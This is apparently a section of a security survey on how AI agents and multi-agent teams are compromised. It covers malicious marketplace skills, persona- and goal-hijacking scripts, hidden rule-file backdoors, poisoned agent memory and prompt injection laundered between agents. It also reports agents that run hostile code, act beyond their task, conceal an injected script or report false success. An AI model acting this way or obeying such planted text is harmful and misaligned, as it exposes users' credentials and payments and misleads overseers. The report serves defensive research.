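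ClawHub, SkillsDirectory and Skills.sh all introduced automated scans after reports of malicious skills, and now show users the results. ClawHub uses a language model and VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files with many antivirus engines. SkillsDirectory applies more than fifty fixed rules and moderates submissions, and Skills.sh uses several outside scanners. Even so, Li and colleagues write that no major community marketplace requires a security review before publication. OpenAI required a review, with automated and human checks, for ChatGPT plugins, which it withdrew in 2024.

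Marketplace security scans miss many malicious skills. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, three sites that advertised security checks. Stricter settings would flag many harmless skills too. In *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the strongest scanner tested, from the software company Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 popular skills that the researchers treated as harmless.

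Suppose a marketplace holds 100,000 skills and 270 of them are malicious, which is about the share that Wang and colleagues found. A scanner with Sentry's rates would catch roughly 266 of them but also flag more than 23,000 harmless skills, so about 99 in every 100 alarms would be false. A marketplace could hardly block every flagged skill, so it has to employ human reviewers or publish the warnings and let users decide.

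A skill can also change after the user has approved it. Li and colleagues point out that approval applies to the skill's name, not to a particular version, so a modified skill stays approved and the user is not asked again. The original author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, could make the change. If a skill fetches instructions or code from a web address when it runs, whoever controls that address can replace the content after any review.

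Marketplaces that only link to GitHub are also vulnerable to account name changes. When a GitHub user renames their account, a stranger can sometimes register the old name and recreate the repository there, and a marketplace that still points to the old address will deliver the stranger's version. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed in this way through seven abandoned repositories. The median skill had 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names and did not report any attacks that used this weakness.

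Removing a malicious skill from a marketplace does not remove it from the agents that already have it. Skills are plain folders, and the standard has no way to recall them.

### The ClawHub campaign and a larger one in July

In early 2026, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Antiy CERT, the incident-response team of a Chinese security company, later counted 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts.

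Li and colleagues combine several vendors' accounts of how the campaign worked. At the time, ClawHub accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. Users who installed the skills received programs that steal API keys, saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data from macOS and Windows computers.

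Koi's count is about 12% of the skills it examined, whereas Antiy's is a total of uploads. Dividing Antiy's total by the size of the marketplace on any one day would therefore give a misleading rate.

A later campaign appears much larger. Li and colleagues cite a report by Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, on malicious skills that accumulated more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The skills collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and the tokens that developers use to publish software. The hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of being notified, but copies survived on mirror sites and users' machines.

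Zenity's figure of 1.7 million counts installations, not victims. Some of the targets were automated build machines, which may install the same skill again for every job, so one company could account for thousands of installations. Mitiga, another security vendor, has also seen attackers inflate these numbers by using automated accounts to download malicious skills in bulk and make them look popular. An installed skill may also never run, or may run in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing. The number of people or firms that lost something could therefore be far below 1.7 million, and it can't be estimated from the published total.

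### Why estimates of the malicious share differ

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from less than one per cent to nearly half. The table lists four counts in which somebody judged individual skills to be malicious. Each share is the last count divided by the number of skills checked.

| Who counted | Registries and date | Skills checked | Judged malicious | Share |
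|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | ClawHub, early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | ClawHub and Skills.sh, early 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, 2026 | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |

The choice of registry explains much of the spread. Liu and colleagues did not include ClawHub, so their 157 cases contain nothing that appeared only there. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 230 of the 400 cases came from ClawHub. Only 35 came from SkillsMP, although it listed over 546,000 skills in March 2026, compared with ClawHub's 30,000. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, 44% of ClawHub's skills contain a script, compared with 12 to 16% on the other sites.

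The share of malicious skills a survey finds depends on when it is done, because attackers upload in bursts. Koi examined a small marketplace during a campaign. A later survey there would have found more legitimate skills and fewer of the attackers' uploads, since platforms remove what vendors report.

A single attacker can also account for much of the total. One publisher was responsible for 85 of Liu and colleagues' 157 cases. Its skills were nearly identical, but each impersonated a different brand. Counting that publisher as one case would lower the share from 0.16% to about 0.07%. All 85 skills matter when estimating the risk to a user who chooses a skill at random, but they count as one when estimating how many attackers are active.

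Snyk, a software security company, scanned 3,984 skills, and Guo and colleagues put the number of confirmed malicious payloads in that study at 76. The title of Snyk's report gives 1,467 malicious payloads, a figure that Wang and colleagues repeat. But 1,467 is 36.8% of the skills scanned, which is the share that Holzbauer and colleagues give for skills with fairly minor failings such as a hard-coded API key. Careless authors far outnumber hostile ones, and a firm might reasonably avoid both, but only the hostile ones are trying to place a malicious agent.

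False alarms account for the highest estimates. Holzbauer and colleagues compared scanners that individually flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, 8,402 skills drew a warning from at least one scanner. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

The researchers then took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and asked a language model whether the rest of the GitHub repository explained the suspicious behaviour. For example, a skill that runs commands on a remote server looks alarming until it is read as part of a project for managing servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This percentage covers only skills that had already been flagged, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. The test also left out ClawHub, where the known attacks were concentrated, and an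 attacker could make a malicious skill look legitimate by building a plausible repository around it.

The two low figures in the table may be underestimates. Liu and colleagues ran each of 4,287 suspicious skills in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds and confirmed only those that misbehaved. They also reviewed a sample of 413 skills that had not misbehaved and found that 93% contained dormant triggers the test had failed to set off. They did not establish that all of this dormant code was hostile. If all of it was, the true share would be about 4%, some 25 times the published one.

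In an independent test, Wang and colleagues ran the scanner from that study on 100 known malicious skills, and it caught nine. They add that its makers built it to survey the ecosystem, not as a dedicated detector. Their own 400 cases come from a manual review of 620 alarms, and the platforms had not yet confirmed those cases. It seems fair to say that well under 1% of skills on the large indexes are confirmed as malicious, that the true share could be several times higher, and that ClawHub was much worse for a few weeks.

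### What real attackers put in skills

To find out what malicious skills do, Guo and colleagues collected 703 real examples from ClawHub. They started from public disclosures, searched for other skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted files from the revision history on GitHub. Two researchers read every skill before including it. The collection comes from cases that somebody had already noticed, so it can show what known attackers did but not how common they are.

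In 607 of the 703 skills (86.3%), the instructions claimed that the skill first needed another program, which was the malware. In one example, a skill for working with Google's office software told the agent to download and run a helper program with a trustworthy-sounding name, and the agent treated this as part of setup. Fraudulent emails use the same trick when they ask an employee to install an urgent update, but here the target is a language model with permission to install software.

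The rest was mainly ordinary theft. Of the 703 skills, 609 delivered malware, 33 stole credentials, 18 took other data, 15 tried to gain higher privileges, 7 ran code from elsewhere and 12 attacked the agent itself. The published counts leave the other nine unexplained. Two accounts uploaded 569 of the skills, so the percentages mostly describe the habits of a couple of groups.

Few of these skills would have produced a malicious team member in the sense used here. If the invoice team's coding agent installed one, the malware would steal passwords from the computer while the agent kept repairing scripts and reporting honestly to the orchestrator. This would be a serious breach, but an experiment in which one agent lies to the others would model it poorly. The attacker could later use the stolen access to alter an agent's instructions, though nothing in Guo and colleagues' account suggests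 that these attackers did so. Cryptocurrency was a more immediate target, and 247 of the skills belonged to one campaign to steal it.

Other collections contain more attacks on the agent's instructions. Wang and colleagues class 26 of their 400 cases (6.5%) as instruction override or deception. Liu and colleagues class 16 of their 157 skills (about 10%) as "agent hijackers", which override the agent's instructions without downloading code to run. One, an email skill, made the agent send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address and keep this from the user. Another, for Slack, forbade the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions.

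The email skill shows how a member can turn malicious after joining. The agent keeps its role and does its job properly, but each message it sends also serves the attacker. If the invoice team used such a skill to write to suppliers, the orchestrator would detect nothing wrong, because every supplier would receive the right email.

Instruction attacks may be more common than any of these shares suggest, because they are harder to notice. In Guo and colleagues' tests, VirusTotal, an antivirus service suited to recognising malware files, caught 99.3% of the real malware-delivery skills. It caught only 21.6% of the whole benchmark, which includes many generated instruction attacks. A collection that begins with public disclosures is therefore biased towards attacks that are easier to detect. However, there is also an economic reason for instruction attacks to be rare, since theft pays immediately,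 while an attacker who rewrites an agent's goals must wait for the agent to do something profitable.

### Skills that rewrite an agent's identity or goals

The 12 skills that attacked the agent itself make up 1.7% of the real sample. Guo and colleagues label five as goal hijacking, three as instruction override, two as role hijacking, one as a safety bypass and one as content manipulation. They define role hijacking as replacing an agent's identity through persona injection. This is the technique that laboratories use most, and it appears in exactly two of the 703 skills, or 0.3%. Adding the five goal-hijacking skills, which covertly redirected the agent's task, brings the total to seven, or 1%.

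Guo and colleagues describe two skills in detail, moltbookagent and publish-dist. The skills' instructions describe the agent as an independent being with a mission to expand. A helper script then finds the sentence in the agent's prompt that states its purpose and replaces it with one saying that the agent serves a named person and his project. The script also adds standing orders to collect other agents' system prompts and spread the project to those agents. Guo and colleagues do not say whether these are the two skills they label as role hijacking, though the description fits.

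This is the closest real-world case to the persona injection used in these studies. Much like an experimenter, the attacker gave the agent a new character and a new loyalty in writing, and also targeted the agents around it. But this attacker had to publish a package, wait for someone to install it and rely on a script having permission to change the prompt.

It is unknown whether this ever worked. The two reviewers read the real skills to determine what they contained, and Guo and colleagues report no case of an agent adopting the new purpose or passing it to a second agent. Li and colleagues list the spread of instructions from a skill-controlled agent to others as a threat, but they apparently inferred it from how such systems work rather than from any observed case. The grade "observed in real attacks" therefore applies only to the attempt.

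Guo and colleagues' laboratory results don't fill that gap. The researchers had a language model write 228 role-hijacking skills, then ran them in a real coding agent to confirm that each contained a genuine attack. Of these, 187 (82%) passed. A skill passed if the agent either took on the new role or recognised the attack and refused, so the 82% is not a success rate, and quoting it as one would overstate the danger by an unknown amount.

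Two other real skills show how an attacker can keep control of an agent without changing its personality. One added a command to Claude Code's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked the skill again. The other placed a rule above its ordinary instructions that limited the agent to one fixed reply and barred it from explaining what it was doing. The first is probably more serious for a team, because the agent could remain compromised after the firm deleted the skill.

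### Complete agents and role definitions

There is very little evidence about complete agents that are malicious. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 755,297 custom GPTs in the GPT Store, which found that 2,051 (about 0.3%) broke OpenAI's policies, including by leaking private information and generating harmful content. The count doesn't separate GPTs that pass users' data to their creators, which fit the definition of a malicious agent, from those that write forbidden text for willing users, which break the store's rules but don't serve an attacker. These GPTs also served individual users and didn't work with other agents they could mislead.

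None of these studies describes a company adding a complete agent from a commercial store to a team and finding it working for someone else. For now, that route has the lowest grade of evidence, "only assumed". Role definitions, which none of the studies counted separately, have the same grade.

The skill cases still make a malicious role definition plausible. Both are text files that developers share on GitHub, and a malicious instruction works in much the same way in either. A role definition can change an agent's purpose without a script, because the file exists to state that purpose. But it doesn't offer the easy profit of a fake prerequisite unless its author adds one. An attacker would have little reason to choose a role definition over a skill to steal passwords, but might choose one to make a particular team reach a particular wrong decision.

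## System prompts and instruction files that users can write

Several products let ordinary employees write an agent's instructions, and coding agents also follow instruction files that outside contributors can propose. An attacker who can write the instructions directly doesn't need to publish a skill and wait for someone to install it. The danger depends on who can write the instructions and whose work the agent affects.

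### Who can write an agent's instructions

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* explains that an agent's owner can invite individual colleagues as co-authors, who can then edit, share and publish the agent. The owner can also share the agent with a security group or the whole company, but this only lets people chat with it.

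ChatGPT workspace agents, which employees build and share inside their company's ChatGPT account, work similarly. But according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an owner can let an entire group edit the agent. Anyone who joins the group later can rewrite the agent's instructions and publish the new version without asking the owner. Whoever manages the group's membership therefore decides who can edit the instructions.

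Claude Code reads standing instructions from text files named CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, a company's administrators, each user and each project can have separate files, and the project's file is shared with the source code. Claude Code loads every file that applies, starting with the administrators' file, which users can't exclude. If two files conflict, the model may follow either one. The model also writes notes for itself, which Claude Code loads in later sessions.

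| Who writes | What they can write | Whose work it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The system prompt of an agent the company built | Everyone that agent serves |
| Company administrator | Claude Code's company-wide instruction file | Every session on the machines that hold the file |
| Employee with an agent builder | The instructions of a Copilot Studio or ChatGPT workspace agent | Everyone who uses the agent |
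| End user | A personal Claude Code file | That user's own sessions |
| Repository contributor | A project's CLAUDE.md or sub-agent file | Everyone who runs Claude Code on a copy of the project |
| The agent itself | Claude Code's memory notes | Later sessions on the same project and machine |

These texts differ in how strongly they bind the model. The model receives a CLAUDE.md file as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will comply. A sub-agent file, Claude Code's version of a role definition, contains the sub-agent's system prompt. A hostile file of either kind can influence only actions that the administrator's managed settings allow. It can't lift a ban that those settings place on a command, because the software enforces them whatever the model decides.

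Text can also change from data into instructions. A project's README file is normally data, which a coding agent might not open. But a CLAUDE.md file can import other files, and Anthropic uses a README as an example. If CLAUDE.md imports the README, Claude Code loads it at the start of every session, so anyone who can edit the README gains instruction access, perhaps without the project's owners noticing.

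### When the author harms someone else

Suppose an analyst has a private team of agents that prepares her reports, and she writes a harmful character into one agent's instructions. She may get bad reports or be using the team for something her employer forbids. This is misuse rather than an intrusion, because she controls the team and is the only person it serves.

Defences against intruders don't address this kind of misuse, often by design. For example, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that looks at which parts of a model's input led it to call a tool (*What Guides the Agent?*). They assume that the user is honest and search only material from outside providers. That scope is sensible for prompt injection, but the detector would not examine a hostile character written into the agent's own system prompt.

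If the analyst's agent also does work for colleagues or customers, she is an insider who can harm other people with only an account and the right to build or edit an agent. *Taming OpenClaw* describes a related attacker, the "malicious tenant", an authorised user who tries to break out of an isolated space and reach other users' data. A hostile author in a shared agent builder has an easier job, because colleagues are supposed to use the agent and so there may be no isolation to break.

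Someone without an account at the victim's company can get instructions into its coding agent by contributing an instruction file to a code repository. If the project accepts the file, the victim's coding agent loads it when someone works on a copy of the project.

A persona-injection experiment usually models an insider, such as an employee who can edit one agent in a shared workflow. That employee has the same access as the experimenter, and the attack harms whoever needed the agents' work. The experiment can also model a contributor who writes a sub-agent file, since that file supplies a complete system prompt. It is a poor model of a user who corrupts their own private team of agents, because nobody else loses anything when the task fails.

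He et al. point out that the prompts of a team's members jointly define how the team collaborates, so hijacking different roles can have different effects. An experiment that corrupts the orchestrator is therefore weak evidence of what an employee could do by editing only a minor helper's prompt.

### A helper agent in the invoice workspace

Suppose the firm built its invoice team in Copilot Studio. A clerk in another department offers a helper agent that finds the right purchase order when a supplier forgets to include the number. The clerk secretly wants the firm to pay false invoices from a friend's company.

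Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* lists the conditions for one agent to call another. Both must be in the same environment, the container in which a company groups its agents and data. The clerk must have published the helper and left it open to connections from other agents, which is the default. The employee who maintains the orchestrator must own the helper, or the clerk must have shared it with them. The clerk can arrange all of this alone if the administrators let the clerk build agents in that environment.

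But the clerk still can't add the helper to the team. The orchestrator's maintainer has to choose it from a list, and Copilot Studio then displays the helper's instructions. A maintainer who reads them would probably notice an order to approve one supplier's invoices. The clerk could avoid this by offering a helper with harmless instructions and changing them after the maintainer has added it. Once the clerk publishes the change, the orchestrator uses the new version, and Microsoft describes no second approval. Permission to publish changes is the most important permission in the example, because the maintainer's one approval then covers whatever the clerk writes later.

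The clerk has less control over how often the orchestrator calls the helper. Copilot Studio keeps a local copy of the helper's description, which the maintainer can edit, and the clerk's later changes don't update it. The clerk therefore can't attract extra tasks by exaggerating what the helper can do after it joins, whereas an A2A provider might do so by editing its Agent Card.

When the orchestrator calls the helper, it passes on the conversation history unless the maintainer has turned this off. The helper needs only one invoice, but the history might include other suppliers' bank details. The clerk could use those details even if every false match failed.

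The payment checker determines whether a false match leads to a payment. If the checker looks up the purchase order in the firm's records, it should find that the order belongs to another supplier. If it accepts the helper's match as proof, it will queue the payment, and then only a person who reviews the queue can stop it.

The helper may also have its own tools, so it matters whose credentials they use. Microsoft (2026) states that Copilot Studio tools use the end user's credentials by default, although the same post mentions some tools that default to the maker's. The end user's credentials are safer when an ordinary employee uses an agent that a manager built. They could be riskier when a hostile clerk builds an agent that a manager uses, because a tool could open records that the manager can see and the clerk can't. The manager might have to authorise the connection first, but would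 have little reason to refuse a helper that the firm already uses.

Approval settings have a similar weakness if the attacker controls them. By default, ChatGPT workspace agents need a person's approval before they send, edit or delete anything through a connected app. The builder can switch this off for some apps, so the default protects users from a careless builder but not from a hostile one. Administrators have stronger controls. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), they decide who can build and publish agents, which apps and actions are available, and which values an action accepts across the workspace. They can also retrieve a log of every change to every agent, which would show when the clerk rewrote the instructions.

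Some companies use simpler builders with fewer checks. Microsoft says that sharing an agent directly from the agent builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot involves minimal governance and no approval flow. But colleagues who receive the agent can't edit it, and Microsoft says its answers leave out sources the user doesn't have permission to see.

### Calling a colleague's agent

The clerk might not need to join the invoice team. Copilot Studio also lets the clerk build a new agent that calls one of the team's agents, if that agent's owner has shared it with the clerk. The team's agent then takes instructions from the clerk's malicious agent.

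In Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents*, researchers built a customer-support agent in Copilot Studio that could send email from its owner's mailbox. They then played an insider, such as an employee about to leave, who connected a second agent to it and used its email tool to send messages that appeared to come from the company. The insider's agent had a record of the call, but the support agent's activity page did not. The support agent's owner also had no way within Copilot Studio to see which agents had connected to it.

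This attack depended on two choices by the support agent's owner. The email tool ran with the owner's credentials, so anyone who could call the agent could send mail as the owner. The agent also accepted connections, as new agents do by default. Zenity Labs writes that all other agents in the environment can then call it, but Microsoft requires the person making the connection to own the agent or have access to it. The risk is therefore greatest for agents that employees have shared widely.

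Such agents exist. Microsoft's 2026 post lists ten mistakes its security staff repeatedly find in customers' systems, including agents shared with the whole company, agents that require no login and agents that use their maker's credentials. Other agents keep running after their owner has left, so a departing employee's hostile agent might outlast the employee's account. Microsoft doesn't report how many companies make these mistakes or how many attackers have exploited them. It also sells the product it recommends for finding the mistakes.

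Digital Watch's *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections* reported that hackers were exploiting the connection feature. The Zenity Labs post doesn't support that claim, since it describes a demonstration and mentions no victim. eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* correctly calls the work a proof of concept. The right grade is "shown on a shipped product". Zenity Labs has a commercial interest because its parent company sells a tool that displays these connections.

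Datadog Security Labs demonstrated another attack with a Copilot Studio agent. The agent's login button sent users to a page that asked them to grant access to their accounts, and the agent then passed the access token to the attacker. This attack has the same grade, but it relied on the login settings rather than hostile instructions, and it targeted the person who clicked the button.

### Instruction files in shared repositories

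Coding agents give outsiders a more direct way to write standing instructions. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a test by the security company Pillar Security on two widely used coding assistants, both of which read rule files that set out how a project's code should look. The researchers wrote a rule file that seemed to contain ordinary advice about web pages but also held instructions in characters invisible to people.

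They then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent produced one that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and its reply didn't mention the script. A video shows the same attack on GitHub Copilot. The attack could therefore work on both products in early 2025, but Karliner doesn't report a success rate or a comparison with a visible instruction. Newer models may respond differently.

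An attacker could spread such a file through a proposed change to a public project, a starter template or a website where developers share rules. Once the file is in a project, it affects every team member who uses the assistant there, whether or not the attacker knows who they are. Copies of the project usually include it too.

Cursor and GitHub replied that users were responsible for this risk, but in May 2025 GitHub added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden text. The warning makes hidden text less useful to an attacker. However, a reviewer could still approve a malicious rule written in plain words if it looks like a normal coding convention.

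OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* (2025) records the finding in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but an entry there is not evidence of a real attack. PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor*, an entry in a third-party database, labels the case an exercise. Karliner describes only the researchers' own tests, so this technique also gets the grade "shown on a shipped product".

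The invoice team's coding agent could load such a file even if no outsider could change the firm's own repository. Claude Code reads a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder when it opens other files there. If the firm copies an open-source library for reading PDF files into its project, and the library has its own CLAUDE.md, the library's maintainers could write instructions for the firm's coding agent. The firm can exclude the file, but somebody has to notice it first.

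Sub-agent files would give the contributor even more control. Anthropic recommends storing a project's sub-agents with its source code so that the whole team can use and improve them. According to its 2025 documentation, a project's sub-agent overrides a user's own one of the same name and inherits all the main agent's tools unless its file lists specific ones. A contributor could therefore add a hostile "code-reviewer" that replaces the one a developer normally uses. This would be persona injection by someone outside the company, though a maintainer would still have to accept the file. Karliner's test changed the rules of a single assistant, so it doesn't show how a team of agents would respond to a hostile sub-agent.

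### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An agent that keeps a memory between sessions writes some of its own standing instructions. In *Taming OpenClaw*, researchers planted a false rule in an OpenClaw agent's memory, and the agent refused harmless requests in later sessions because of it. This is another attack shown on a shipped product, carried out on the researchers' own installation. One successful manipulation can therefore outlast the conversation in which it happened, but the paper reports a single case and doesn't measure how often the agent would store such a rule.

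The number of people a false note affects depends on where the agent keeps it. Claude Code stores its notes on one machine and separates them by project, so a false note doesn't spread to colleagues who work on the same code on other machines, as one in a team's shared memory could. Claude Code loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file at the start of each session, but the user can read and delete the notes. If an OpenClaw agent has permission to edit the configuration file that supplies part of its system prompt, someone who can influence the agent for one session may be able to change its instructions permanently.

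## Trusted agents turned by what they read or what they run on

An attacker who can't publish a skill or edit an instruction file may still be able to send the team something to read. If the invoice team's document reader follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, the attacker gains an agent on the team that the firm built itself and whose reports the other agents accept. An attacker who controls the model or machine that the document reader runs on can take it over without sending it anything.

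### How planted text becomes a colleague's report

Suppose the orchestrator asks the document reader for the bank account on a new invoice. The reader's software puts the invoice text into the model's context, next to the orchestrator's request. The model cannot reliably tell which parts of this text to follow, so it may treat a sentence in the invoice as an instruction. It might then report that the supplier has changed banks and that someone has already verified the new account. The payment checker gets this report from the usual sender in the usual format, and nothing in it shows that these claims came from the supplier.

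*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as laundering, because an honest agent makes an attacker's request look like its own output. The paper classes it as a "confused deputy" problem, an old computer security term for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

They also distinguish the content that agents exchange from the status reports used to direct the work, such as error messages and progress updates. A false account number corrupts one payment, but a false report that a file won't open can change which agent the orchestrator calls next, because orchestrators are designed to try another approach when a step fails.

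### Whether colleagues trust the report more than the original

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models available in July 2025. In one setup, a single agent read a document containing hidden hostile text and could run commands itself. Fifteen of the 18 models ran the attacker's malware. In another setup, the agent that read the document could not run commands and had to ask a second agent to do it. All 18 models ran the malware, including the three that had refused in the first setup.

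The 100% figure needs some care. The researchers tried six hostile texts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if a single attempt worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that a model gets this label after 18 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{18}.$$

A model that fell for 5% of attempts would get the label about 60% of the time, and one that fell for 10% would get it about 85%. The result therefore shows that every model failed at least once, not that every request from another agent succeeds. The second agent's job was also to carry out the instructions it received, so it may have obeyed because of that job as much as because another agent was asking.

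In other tests, agents followed each other's instructions less often. In the six-agent team of *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, instructions planted in tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, and instructions in messages between agents succeeded in 31%. The two attacks used different texts, so trust may not be the only reason for the gap. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 31% assumes that the sending agent is already compromised. If it does, and the two steps are independent, a planted instruction would compromise one agent and then a second in about 13% of attempts (43% × 31%).

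In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a laboratory of seven agents that ran on OpenAI models from 2024. Once the agents had begun a normal task, the researchers sent one of them a hostile instruction intended to destroy the laboratory's equipment and watched it spread. They never sent it directly to the manager, whose authority might have helped the attack, or to the agent that operated the robot, which would probably have acted without telling anyone.

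With no defence, 76.7% of runs ended without the harmful action. Some agents passed the instruction on as an urgent order, some sent vague warnings and others refused. In one run with a defence, the first agent turned malicious, but its message made the others suspicious and they warned one another. Results depended heavily on the model, and half the undefended runs on GPT-4o mini ended with the harmful action.

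*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) also found little spread, in a much smaller experiment. The researchers put several agents in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. In one case that agent leaked the secret, but the other two agents did not repeat it. This shows that a leak doesn't always spread, but with three to five runs per test on a small Llama 3 model, there were too few runs to estimate how often it does. A message from another agent can clearly persuade a model that resisted a document, but these studies don't support assuming that every turned agent will turn many others.

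### Attacks that redirect the whole team

Triedman and colleagues attacked teams of agents built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, using near-default settings. A typical team had an orchestrator, a file reader, a web browser, a coder and an agent that ran code, none of them malicious. The user asked the team to look at a web page that the attacker controlled, which contained hostile text disguised as an error report. The attack succeeded if the team ran a program that would give the attacker control of the computer.

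The reported success rates for the web attack range from 45% to 64%, averaged over up to four models from 2024. But the averages for AutoGen don't match the figures for individual models. With its Magentic-One orchestrator, the attack succeeded 58%, 88%, 88% and 33% of the time on the four models, an average of 67%, but the published average is 58%. For all three AutoGen orchestrators, the published averages fit the individual results for a different attack, which used a hostile file on the user's own disk, so the two sets of averages were probably swapped. If the individual figures are right, the web attack succeeded on average between 49% and 77% of the time, depending on the orchestrator.

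The same models often refused when the user openly asked for the harmful action. GPT-4o never complied, GPT-4o mini complied in 6% of cases, and the two Gemini models complied in about 40%. Three older prompt-injection texts worked in at most 1% of runs. Triedman and colleagues conclude that they have found a new class of attack that works where prompt injection fails. However, they tested only a small sample of known injections, and their own attack is also text that agents read as data and then follow. The result shows that text aimed at a team's workflow can succeed where older texts fail, but not that teams resist prompt injection.

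Small changes to the attack also had a large effect on how often it worked. When the page contained both the false error and the harmful program, the attack's average success rate against AutoGen fell to around 20%. A screenshot of the text worked in 27% to 36% of runs. On Crew AI, a web attack that tried to steal personal data succeeded in 3% to 27% of runs, depending on which models ran the orchestrator and the other agents.

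One member's refusal did not reliably protect the team. In an AutoGen run, the coder refused to write a malicious program, so the file reader wrote one as an example and labelled it dangerous, and the agent responsible for running code then executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coder recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code but reported success to the orchestrator. Another team described a harmless file, then explored the folder without being asked and ran a hostile file it found there. These are individual observations without a rate, but they suggest that a cautious payment checker protects the invoice team only if no other member can reach the payment queue.

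*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, by the security company Trail of Bits, rebuilt the basic attack with Google's Agent Development Kit. The system had an orchestrator, a web browsing agent and an agent that ran code. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, the browsing agent passed the page's hostile code to the code-running agent, which executed it. In a variation, the browsing agent had a malicious tool with a reassuring name. The tool inserted hostile instructions into the agent's results when a page contained particular content.

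Another demonstration gave the browsing agent a memory for user preferences. A hostile page made it save a false preference for immediately sending any code it found to the code agent. When the user later visited a different page, the browsing agent followed that preference. The company also built a loop in which the code agent created a web page, and the browsing agent read instructions there that changed its memory. In a loop like this, the visible damage can come long after the first hostile page, which makes the source harder to find.

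The demonstrations also included a security check that examined text from web pages but missed instructions that arrived by another route. Trail of Bits built the teams itself and published no success rates, so these cases are laboratory evidence of what is possible.

### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found a related weakness in Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's platform for managing company tickets and records. Researchers chose the members of all the teams above, but Now Assist agents can look for other agents during a task, even if nobody has put them in a workflow together. The product's software finds a suitable agent and passes it the work.

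AppOmni's researcher set up two ServiceNow agents, one to categorise tickets and one to read, create and change records. Only an administrator could talk to them. He then created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and that user submitted a ticket with hostile instructions in its description.

When the administrator had the first agent handle this ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited the second. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of the person who starts the conversation, so they carried out the attacker's instructions with the administrator's rights. In other tests, the agents gave the attacker an administrator role or emailed records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was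 on throughout.

The attacker didn't need to know which agent could change records, because they could use the planted text to tell the first agent to look for help. Here the product connected the agents while they were working, whereas in the Copilot Studio example a person had to connect the clerk's helper to the invoice team.

By default, Now Assist groups agents on the same channel into one team and makes them discoverable. The attack also needs the agents' tools to run without a person's approval. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for powerful tools and putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

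AppOmni writes that ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researcher, Aaron Costello, saying it "isn't a bug in the AI". The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, classes the work as risk research rather than an incident report, so the right grade is "shown on a shipped product". AppOmni sells a monitoring tool for such attacks, and it published worked examples without a success rate.

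### What a new sub-agent inherits

Some agents create new members while they work, and a new member may inherit hostile text that its parent has read. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent that holds a continuing conversation receives a copy of its parent's full context, including the chat history and tool settings. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, describe this with sets. If parent $a$ creates child $b$ at time $t_0$, and $m$ stands for an agent's memory, then

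$$m_b(t_0) = m_a(t_0).$$

Any hostile text in the parent's memory at $t_0$ is then also in the child's. If somebody later removes it from the parent, the child still has its copy.

The researchers tested the inheritance on a near-default OpenClaw installation. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user mentioned a particular word, then had it create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they used the word with the sub-agent, it read out the file too. They report that their attacks also worked with models from five other suppliers, including GPT-5.2-Codex, which suggests the cause is OpenClaw's design rather than one model's weakness.

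In this test, the researchers gave the main agent the rule themselves, so it shows how a rule spreads after an agent accepts it, not how an attacker would get it accepted. They also inferred from the way OpenClaw copies memory that a child could keep hostile text after its parent was cleaned, but they didn't test this. In their closest test, the main agent recorded a shared file as safe although a sub-agent had changed its contents.

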